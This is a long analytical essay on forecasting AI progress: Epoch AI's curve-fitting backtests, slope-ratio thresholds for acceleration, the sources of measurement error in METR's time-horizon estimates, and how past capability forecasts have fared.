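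### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared types by how well they predicted new models. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest was one straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed a single bend. The other five were smooth curves that could steepen by varying amounts, from one whose slope grows very slowly to a hyperbola. None of the smooth curves could flatten, so the study mainly tested steady progress against acceleration and was poorly suited to finding a slowdown.

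To compare the curves, Epoch AI ran a backtest with an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on models from the following six months. It then repeated the test, adding one model to the fit each time, until the data ran out. It calculated errors for several forecast horizons, from the next model to a year ahead, but chose six months as the main one.

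They also selected the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score on each day, one with smoothing between records and one without. Smoothing matters because a company that splits one improvement into five releases would otherwise seem to progress faster. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

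Finally, the researchers checked whether the winning curve depended on a few results. They left out one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily series, and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single metric, several of the steepening curves also predicted well, so the evidence for acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any particular form of it, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

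On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on the benchmark's conditions, which give models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. The series may also be too short to show a change, since it contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three metrics that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

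Fitting two lines also relies on hindsight. Nobody fitting curves in June 2024 could have given reasoning models their own line, because OpenAI didn't release the first ones until that September. The study is therefore better evidence about what happened in 2024 than about whether anyone can predict the next change of speed.

### How much of the change was a jump

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The change of slope c was therefore about 8 points a year. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, Epoch's fitted line was at 137.3 for reasoning models and 132.6 for other models, so the jump J was about 4.7 points.

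The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the frontier trend was 18 points above the old line's projection, and only about a quarter of that gap came from the jump.

AI Impacts' ten-year limit for a substantial discontinuity is far too coarse for a series like this one, and a useful limit for AI would be measured in months. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. That 36-point gain equals less than six years of progress at the old rate, so it would not have counted as a substantial discontinuity even if it had happened overnight.

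The scores of individual models make the division between reasoning and other models less convincing. The record for models without reasoning training rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, and then by 11 in the following year, up to GPT-4.5. The slope of 6 averages a year with almost no progress and a year of progress almost as fast as that of the reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the first year may not have been quite so slow, but METR's data show the same pattern. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster trend to around February or March 2024, about half a year before the first reasoning model, and finds several models without built-in reasoning on that trend. Reasoning training probably explains the jump better than it explains the whole change of slope.

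The type also depends on when the period starts. Progress accelerated from 2023 to 2026, but the ECI frontier followed a nearly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, so someone who looks only at reasoning models should call progress steady. A shorter period can suggest that progress is slowing. Between late April and mid-August 2026, the record ECI score rose by less than one point while the trend rose by more than four. The record was still inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, though, so this could easily have been an ordinary gap between strong models.

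### A ratio of 1.95 and a threshold of 2

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried to detect accelerations automatically. Their program fits two straight lines to the scores of frontier models, choosing the breakpoint itself, and reports an acceleration if the later slope is more than twice the earlier one. When they tested it on simulated data, it raised many false alarms.

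On the real data, the program put the breakpoint in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it. The ratio is 1.95, which does not count as acceleration under the program's rule. A later slope of 0.705 would have counted. Over the year and a half from the breakpoint to the newest models, the two later slopes differ by only about 0.02 units, compared with the 0.14 units between GPT-5 and o3. Ho and colleagues sensibly still describe the change as noticeable.

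Related analyses of the same index fall on both sides of the threshold:

| Analysis | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, late 2025 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 | 2.2 |

Part of the difference comes from the type of change each method allows. The analysis with data to December 2025 required its two lines to meet at the breakpoint, so it could fit a jump only by changing the slopes. The September 2026 analysis grouped models by kind instead of by date and fitted a separate line to each group.

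The uncertainty within a single analysis is much larger than the differences between analyses. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of 1.85, and the breakpoint could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence that the speed changed is stronger. When the researchers randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than one in 90% of cases on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and in about 80% on a stricter one. It is thus fairly safe to say that progress accelerated, but the odds that it became at least twice as fast are close to even.

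A single breakpoint may also be the wrong description. Ho and colleagues point out that real accelerations may be more continuous, in which case the estimated breakpoint is only a convenient place to change the slope of the fitted line.

### Whether sharper tests bent the trend

Lewis's suspicion that changing tests produced part of the 2024 acceleration applies to all these analyses.

The argument depends on discrimination, meaning how sharply a test separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. Suppose models improve by a steady 5 points a year, and researchers switch from a test like WeirdML to one like ARC-AGI. Anyone who assumed the tests were equally sharp would think progress had jumped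 from 5 points a year to 13.

Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as sharp as older ones, or about 2 times without a statistical penalty that pulls the benchmarks' slopes closer together. If uncorrected, a factor of 1.5 would explain much of a slope ratio of 1.85, and a factor of 2 would explain all of it. The new tests also concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. The one metric that showed no acceleration, WeirdML V2, is less sharp and did not change in the middle of the series.

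The best reply is that Epoch AI's index already uses each benchmark's slope to correct for sharpness, so a faster rise in scores on a sharper test need not produce a faster rise in estimated capability. But this correction assumes that all the benchmarks' curves have the same shape, which Lewis questions.

No slope estimate can correct for a change in what the tests measure. If new benchmarks reward multi-step reasoning, the general index shifts towards models that are good at it. Progress in this kind of reasoning may really have accelerated, but it would be a mistake to describe that as acceleration in general capability. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about programming and mathematics.

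METR's trend is more exposed to the problem because METR fits one curve per model across all its tasks. Its shortest tasks are single steps, while the longer ones require many. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time. Longer tasks should therefore separate models more sharply. Lewis finds that overall scores began to rise faster around when models had mastered the single steps and moved on to the longer tasks. If Lewis is right, METR's trend and the ECI may share a flaw, and their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems.

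METR's original results, which Epoch AI reproduces, suggest that at least some of the change in speed came from the models rather than the tasks. GPT-4's average score was 36% in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 38% almost a year later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 48% in June 2024. A change in sharpness can make the same improvement look bigger or smaller, but it doesn't easily explain why scores barely rose for almost a year after GPT-4 and then rose quickly.

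WeirdML V2 can't settle the matter either, because its straight-line trend is predicted both by Lewis's explanation and by Epoch AI's explanations (too little targeted training and too little early data). Overall, the evidence supports a real acceleration in programming and mathematics, though its size is uncertain. The evidence is much less informative about capability in general.

### Types that people judge

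Some categories rest on human judgment. AI Impacts found 88 substantial discontinuities but judged only 20 to be "robust", meaning clear departures from a well-established trend. Excluding the rest is reasonable, since a point far from a messy trend is not very surprising, but another researcher might have kept more.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses expert judgment to sort overall AI progress into categories. It gives a panel of experts written descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asks them to predict what share of the panel will eventually choose each as the best match for what happened. The descriptions can include things that no index measures, such as what AI does in science and ordinary jobs. They are also much easier for a government official to picture than a slope ratio.

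Each description combines many developments that may not arrive together. AI might match the rapid description in mathematics and the slow one in robotics, and each panelist would have to decide which matters more. Panelists' standards can also drift. Someone who had expected superhuman AI by 2030 might call the result moderate, while someone who had expected little would call the same result rapid. Because the panel's votes decide the outcome, a forecaster has to predict how the panelists will judge the technology as well as how it will develop.

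Written scenarios also mix the level of AI capability with the speed of progress. If the scenario for rapid progress describes what AI can do in 2030, progress could be fast until 2028, then stop, and still match it. A forecaster would learn little from that match about whether progress will continue after 2030.

### Probabilities instead of a single label

Labels are useful for choosing between a few actions. A company can prepare one plan for steady progress and another for acceleration, and safety policies such as Anthropic's already contain a threshold of this kind. But labels exaggerate small differences near a boundary and hide large ones elsewhere. With a threshold of 2, ratios of 1.95 and 2.05 get different labels, while 1.3 and 1.95 get the same one.

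Giving each type a probability avoids most of this. Epoch AI's ratio is 1.85, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.1. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve in the logarithm of the ratio, the probabilities are about 40% that the speed at least doubled, 55% that it rose by more than a quarter but less than doubled, and 5% that it changed by less than a quarter. Moving the estimate from 1.95 to 2.05 would switch a label from "no" to "yes", but with the same spread it raises the probability of a doubling only from 46% to 54%.

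Probabilities that come only from the fitted lines are too confident, because the interval assumes that the index measures the same thing throughout. A forecaster who thinks there is a 25% chance that sharper tests caused most of the apparent speed-up should lower the probability of a doubling from 40% to about 30%. The 25% is a judgment, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

Probabilities need the same exact definitions as labels, but once those are fixed, people with different tolerances for risk can use the same forecast.

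## Why estimates move when AI has not

In January 2026, METR revised its task collection and remeasured some older models. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214 (METR, 2026). Neither model had changed, but the doubling time implied by these two models alone dropped from 6.2 months to 4.9.

Any measurement can change like this. How much the change matters depends on the quantity being forecast, because the same error can make a slope ratio useless but barely affect a doubling time, or the reverse.

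### How noise grows from level to slope to change of slope

Suppose a forecaster has horizons for n models released at even intervals over T years. Horizons are in doublings (logarithms to base 2), and each has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The forecaster fits a straight line to get the level and the slope, and adds a squared term to look for acceleration:

y = a + bt + ct²

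Here t is the time from the middle of the period. The variances are approximately:

- level in the middle of the period: σ²/n
- slope b: 12σ²/(nT²)
- quadratic coefficient c: 180σ²/(nT⁴)

The level is an average of n measurements, so its variance is σ²/n. The slope's variance is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and the middle of the period. For evenly spread dates, the average squared distance is T²/12, so the sum is nT²/12. The quadratic coefficient's variance is σ² divided by n times the variance of t², which is only T⁴/180 when t is measured from the middle of the period.

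In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR says that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. For a 95% interval, that makes σ about half a doubling. The standard errors are then:

| Data | Level (doublings) | Slope (doublings a year) | Quadratic coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 models in 1 year | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 24 models in 1 year | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
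| 24 models in 2 years | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

With 12 models in a year and a true slope of 3 doublings a year, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 2 to 4, or a doubling time of 3 to 6 months. That is imprecise but usable. The change in slope over the year is estimated much less precisely. Its 95% interval extends about 7.6 doublings a year in each direction, which is more than twice the slope itself.

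Slope ratios have the same problem. If the forecaster splits the year in half and fits a line to each half, each line covers half the models and half the time, so the variance of its slope is eight times as large. The difference between the two slopes has a standard error of 2 doublings a year, four times that of the slope fitted to the whole year.

Twice as many models in the same year would cut all three errors by about 30%. Waiting a second year, with models coming out at the same rate, would cut the slope's error by about two-thirds and the quadratic coefficient's by more than four-fifths. But the longer period helps only if one trend covers both years, and the forecaster is often trying to find out whether it does.

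Forecasts magnify these errors. One year after the last of the 12 models, the fitted straight line's value has a standard error of 0.76 doublings, or a factor of 1.7. If the forecaster fits a quadratic instead, the standard error is 4.3 doublings, or a factor of about 19, even when the true trend is quadratic.

### Errors that models share

The formulas assume that the models' errors are independent, but METR tests models on largely the same tasks, with the same human times. An error in those times affects many models at once.

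If every measurement contains the same error u, the variance of the level becomes σ²/n plus the variance of u. Testing more models shrinks only the first term. The slope doesn't change, because adding the same number of doublings to every point moves the whole line up or down. For the same reason, METR says comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

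An error that varies with task length doesn't cancel as completely. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have true horizons of 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, and each measured horizon has the same error as tasks of about that length.

| Error in the human times | Measured horizons | Doublings in each year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 min, 1 h, 4 h | 2, then 2 | 1 |
| All twice too long | 30 min, 2 h, 8 h | 2, then 2 | 1 |
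| Correct at 15 min, twice too long at 1 h, four times at 4 h | 15 min, 2 h, 16 h | 3, then 3 | 1 |
| Only the 4-hour tasks wrong, twice too long | 15 min, 1 h, 8 h | 2, then 3 | 1.5 |

In the third row, the error stretches the scale evenly. The estimated doubling time is four months instead of six, but the slope ratio is still correct. In the last row, steady progress looks like acceleration.

METR points out in its note that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that varies with length would hardly affect the doubling time. It adds a caveat from Tom Cunningham of METR that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so if METR's staff systematically misjudge how long those tasks take, they could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

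A twofold error at the top has little effect on the long-run trend, because the lengths span a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, and the error adds only one more. The same error matters much more to an estimate for 2025 alone. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate rose from 60 minutes to 320, or 2.4 doublings, so a twofold error at the top would be about 40% of that growth.

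### Too few hard tasks

METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval extends further above the estimate (2.5 doublings) than below it (1.3 doublings) because the model fails too few of METR's tasks for METR to set a firm upper limit.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. (The 14.5 hours seems to predate a correction that METR made in March 2026.)

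A few tasks made that much difference to the estimate for Opus 4.6, which drops to about 7 hours without the public tasks. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR traces the drop almost entirely to the machine-learning problems of RE-Bench. Of three such problems, Opus 4.5 never solved the first and solved the other two in a quarter of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 solved them in 100%, 100% and 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

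Running the same tasks more often adds little information, because an AI's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models soon became too capable for the new tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

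An error in the newest model's estimated horizon also distorts the trend. Suppose the 12 models from before have a true speed of 3 doublings a year, and the newest horizon is estimated one doubling too high. The fitted line then ends about 0.3 doublings too high, and its slope rises from 3 to about 3.5. If the line is fitted to only the last six models, its slope rises from 3 to 4.7. A forecaster who compared the two halves of the year would find a slope ratio of about 1.6 instead of 1 because of that one error.

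Having so few tasks also makes the measure easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks in one important range were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, and that a company could buy training material for just those kinds of tasks. The author doesn't accuse companies of doing this to raise their models' horizons, since companies have other reasons to want models that are good at such work. But if one or two extra successes noticeably raise the horizon, improvement in two narrow skills can look like improvement across software work.

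### Estimated human times

The human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. For tasks without a usable timing, METR relies on an estimate by a researcher or an expert, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of 4.

Random errors like these don't simply average out, because the longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates. Suppose a collection has 20 tasks that really take 4 hours and two that take 16, and one estimate in ten is four times too high. Two of the 4-hour tasks are then labeled as 16-hour tasks, so half the tasks with that label really take 4 hours. A model that can do 4-hour tasks but not 16-hour tasks will appear to succeed at 16-hour tasks half the time.

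METR tried to measure this effect by adding more random error to the human times. It refitted the horizons, tracked how they changed as the error grew, and extrapolated back to an error of zero. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR stresses that the method is uncertain and that the right correction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

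The correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. An error that inflates only the newest horizons looks like acceleration, so the correction matters much more for trends than its size suggests. In the example with 12 models, inflating the newest horizon by as much as METR's correction for Opus 4.6 would add about 1.1 doublings a year to the slope of the last six models.

The 80% horizon is different because noise in the human times lowers it for all the models, so most of the error is shared and cancels from the slope. A forecaster who cares mainly about a change in the speed of progress could therefore compare the 50% and 80% trends, but they aren't independent evidence because METR derives both from the same fitted curve.

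Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the results rest on a very small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. If these people were faster or slower than others by the same factor on every task, the bias would not affect the doubling time. METR's choice of average doesn't affect the doubling time either, but it does shift the date at which a threshold is reached. METR says that an ordinary mean of the successful times would have been about 25% higher than the geometric mean it uses. With a doubling time of four months, that difference would move a threshold date by about six weeks.

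The bias may not be uniform. According to METR, the contractors who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. If the mix of fields changes as tasks get longer, the experience of the people who set the human baseline changes too. ErnestScribbler could not rule out this kind of bias.

### Statistical choices

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. The old method included a penalty for steepness, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. This overstated the horizons of strong models, which succeed on most of METR's tasks, because a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. It also understated the horizons of weak models, which fail most of the tasks, so progress looked faster than it was. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

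METR also tested alternative methods that were not corrections of a mistake. One used the same steepness for every AI's curve. Of the methods METR compared, this one best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours instead of 12.

After METR corrected for noise in the human times, four methods estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Using only the private tasks, the same methods gave between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. All of these estimates come from the same set of attempts.

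These estimates also fall inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, so METR can fairly say that its intervals hold up. But nearly all the reasonable changes lower the estimate, while most of the interval lies above 12 hours. Someone who needs a single number for Opus 4.6 should probably start closer to 8 hours than to 12.

Even the software that runs the tests can appear to affect the estimates. METR switched from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These two changes would shorten the doubling time between the models from 4.4 months to 3.5. Much of the difference was probably chance, since the three models that METR tested with both systems on the new tasks had almost the same horizons on each. But GPT-4o and o3 scored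 significantly higher with Vivaria on the old tasks, so the software may have had some effect.

### Which models count as frontier

METR's original series had 33 models, 17 of which counted as state of the art. The January revision had 14 models, 11 of which counted as state of the art. METR left out some models because they were no longer available, some because they needed different tools, and others because they were far from the frontier when released. These are sensible reasons, but the two trend lines are therefore fitted to different sets of models.

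Charting only record-breaking models also favours lucky measurements. Suppose two equally capable models appear at the same time and each measurement has an independent standard error of half a doubling. The higher measurement, which goes on the chart as the new record, will on average be 0.28 doublings too high.

This bias would be about the same at every date and cancel from the slope if the noise were constant, but the noise has grown. The interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of nearly one doubling, about twice METR's historical figure. With that much error, the higher of the estimates for two equally capable models would be more than half a doubling too high. Errors that the models share reduce the bias, but recent records are probably still too high by more than earlier ones were, which adds a little false acceleration.

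Estimates also depend on access to unreleased models. Anthropic's slope ratio rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added these models, which outsiders can't include in their own estimates.

### Revised tests

In January 2026, METR kept 155 of its original 170 tasks, changed 53 of those, and added 73 new ones. Fewer than half of the 228 tasks in the new set are therefore unchanged from the old one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

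The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval, which began at 129. But that interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks carried over, so the estimate should have moved less than the interval allows. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and acknowledges that the quantity it estimates has changed a little as a result.

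Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured the relation between the two versions. The audit, which covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, takes seven systems that have both an old and a new horizon and fits:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the doubling time unchanged. Costa estimates β at 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, so this stretch in the scale is enough to explain most of the fall to 131 days.

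Seven systems are too few to estimate β precisely, and leaving out one at a time gives values between 1.13 and 1.28. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, which usually makes a fitted slope too low. But the direction is fairly clear, and it agrees with METR's own figures, in which the estimates for the GPT-4 models fell and those for the newer models rose.

An even stretch multiplies both speeds by the same factor, so their ratio should stay the same. The ratio barely changed here. Progress since 2024 was 1.52 times as fast as progress since 2023 on the old tasks, and 1.48 times as fast on the new ones. The two periods overlap, so this isn't a proper slope ratio, but it changed much less than either speed.

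The cancellation fails if only some models get new measurements. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its series starting in 2019 combines their old horizons with new ones for later models. The doubling time for the whole series stayed at 196 days, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before because the stretch applies only to the later part. A forecaster looking for a breakpoint in that series could find one where the tests changed.

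The link between two tests can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The fitted β was 0.98 with log-odds, 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with logarithms of the percentages. The two tests differ in content as well as difficulty, so this comparison is harsher than the one between METR's versions.

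#### Gaps in the public record

Forecasters could judge a sudden change in the trend better if they could check it against other data, such as whether companies had started to use much more computing power for training. But only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. There is no public compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and METR has not measured any of the 35 open-weight systems.

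Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa counted, 52 (73%) come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Those results share tasks, human times and statistical methods, so they are far from 52 independent checks of the trend. A forecaster who sets n to 52 in the variance formulas will greatly underestimate the error.

These percentages describe a sample that one author selected, partly for an analysis of compute and capability, and Costa says it is not a census. Another author could reasonably have included more results from Epoch AI or academic benchmarks, which would have lowered the 73%. The audit also leaves out private data, so companies may be able to check their own trends much better than outsiders can.

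The much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 should help with the shortage of hard tasks. But if METR had to estimate how long most of them take humans, as it did for the previous long tasks, the trend will also depend more on those estimates.

### Which targets move most

The table ranks three targets by how much each source of error changes them. "Level" is the height of the fitted line at the date of the newest model, and "speed" is the slope over the whole period. Because the targets are unlike quantities, the ranking uses the size of each change relative to a difference that would matter to a forecaster: a factor of two in level, a doubling time of four months instead of seven, or a slope ratio of 2 instead of 1.

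| Source of movement | Most sensitive | Next | Least sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few hard tasks | Slope ratio | Speed | Level |
| Human times wrong by the same factor | Level | | Speed and slope ratio (no effect) |
| Human times increasingly wrong as tasks get longer | Level | Speed | Slope ratio (no effect if the stretch is even) |
| Statistical choices that mainly affect the newest models | Slope ratio | Speed | Level |
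| Adding or removing recent frontier models | Slope ratio | Speed | Level |
| Revised tests, with all models retested | Speed | Level | Slope ratio |

The order would be different for a forecast about one specific model, because that model's measured horizon includes the full error, while the fitted line averages the error with those of other models.

A progress type usually depends on the slope ratio and a cutoff. Most small changes to the ratio don't affect the type, but near the cutoff a single task can change it from "steady" to "accelerating". A crossing date depends on both level and speed, so every source in the table can move it. Changes in the level estimate mostly affect dates for near thresholds, while dates for distant thresholds depend more on the speed estimate.

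## Whether forecasts can be checked, and how they have fared

People can score a forecast only if they agree afterwards on what happened. With AI capabilities this is often hard, because researchers replace tests, change their methods and lose access to old models between the forecast and the result.

### What would settle each forecast

Forecasts of scores on a fixed test are the easiest to check, since anyone who has the questions can give them to the newest model. But scores can't exceed 100%, so these forecasts become less informative as models approach that limit. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The 2030 prediction is still open, but it is only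 three points above the present score, so nobody will learn much from the result about four years of progress.

A forecast of a doubling time can't be checked until someone specifies the tasks, models, period and fitting method. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a figure of roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days, for METR's November update. That figure could be used to support a predicted slowdown if compared with 89 days, or a predicted speed-up if compared with 131. Neither comparison is fair, because METR had added new tasks in the meantime.

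A forecast of when a threshold will be crossed can take years to check. METR's 2025 extrapolation predicted that AI would reach a one-month time horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That forecast can't be confirmed before mid-2028, though an earlier crossing could prove it wrong.

Thresholds also need a rule for what counts as reaching them. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But OpenAI also said that its agents needed human intervention more than half the time on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on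 AI Coding Agents*. Both statements can be true because the goal didn't specify a success rate. If it had required 50% success on day-long tasks, OpenAI would probably have missed it.

To check a forecast of a slope ratio, people have to agree on the speed of progress in two periods. The survey question about a threefold speed-up before 2029 also depends on effective compute, and companies rarely publish the data needed to estimate it. Checking a forecast about the type of progress requires either a written rule or a panel of judges, and if there is a panel, the forecaster has to wait for its vote.

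### How a revised test can reverse a verdict

Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster predicted that some model released by the end of August would have a 50% horizon of at least three hours on METR's tasks. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR measured it at 2 hours 18 minutes, so the forecast was wrong. In January 2026 METR revised its task collection and measured the same model at 3 hours 34 minutes, which made the forecast right.

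The forecaster could have prevented this by naming the original 170 tasks. But METR has stopped using that collection for new models, so a longer-range forecast about it might never get a result. Naming "whichever version METR uses on 31 December 2025" guarantees a result, but the forecaster then has to predict METR's revisions as well as AI progress.

Confusion about the forecast itself can have the same effect. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions in AI 2027, their 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error. The forecast was therefore almost exactly right or much too fast, depending on which curve is used.

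### Forecasts of levels

Todd's FrontierMath forecast started too low, and its predicted rate of improvement was even further off. It put scores at 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% at the end of 2030, a gain of about 1.1 a year in log-odds. Models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and scores then rose to 94% in about nine months, a gain of roughly 4.2 a year in log-odds. Had Todd known about the 40% and kept the same rate, the forecast for September 2026 would have been about 60%. Correcting the starting level would thus have removed only about a third of the error in log-odds.

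Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a speed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged the shape of the curve. On a test where capability rises steadily, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. This mistake makes early gains on a hard test seem trivial and the later rise surprising.

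The other forecasts had mixed results. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, which happened in April. Todd's forecast of 6 hours seemed on track in October. Three of Todd's forecasts were inside the stated interval. In both misses, Todd predicted slower progress than occurred. The misses probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than two unrelated errors would be.

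Some forecasts overestimated progress. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. AI 2027 started from a known score, so its error was in the predicted rate of improvement.

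An index that combines many tests should be less affected by a surprise on any one of them. Ho and colleagues ran a backtest from September 2024, in which the earlier trend slightly underestimated the capabilities that followed. This is to be expected, because they date a speed-up to April 2024, and the data up to September included only five months of it. A forecaster who used only the slope from before the speed-up (0.35 units a year instead of 0.69) would have been half a unit too low after 18 months, which is almost a year of progress at the average rate.

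Backtests are easier than real forecasts because researchers choose the method when they already know what came next, and because later benchmark results help determine the scores of earlier models.

### Forecasts of speeds and dates

In 2025, the two obvious doubling times to extrapolate were METR's 207 days (about seven months) for 2019 to early 2025 and 143 days for 2024 alone. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, the slower rate gives about 10 hours for September 2026 and the faster one about 22 hours. That September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can finish tasks that take about a working week, according to Faisal's summary of The Information's report.

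If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 4.4 times in those 17 months. It would have doubled 2.5 times at the slower rate and 3.6 times at the faster one. Part of both errors may come from the tests, since METR's January revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 0.6 doublings. A shift of that size would explain most of the faster forecast's error but only about a third of the slower one's. The slower rate, a doubling every seven months, was therefore probably too slow, while the faster rate may have been nearly right.

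A more recent estimate has been stable so far. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, and in October *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) put it at 129. But the two estimates share many models, so this is a fairly weak test.

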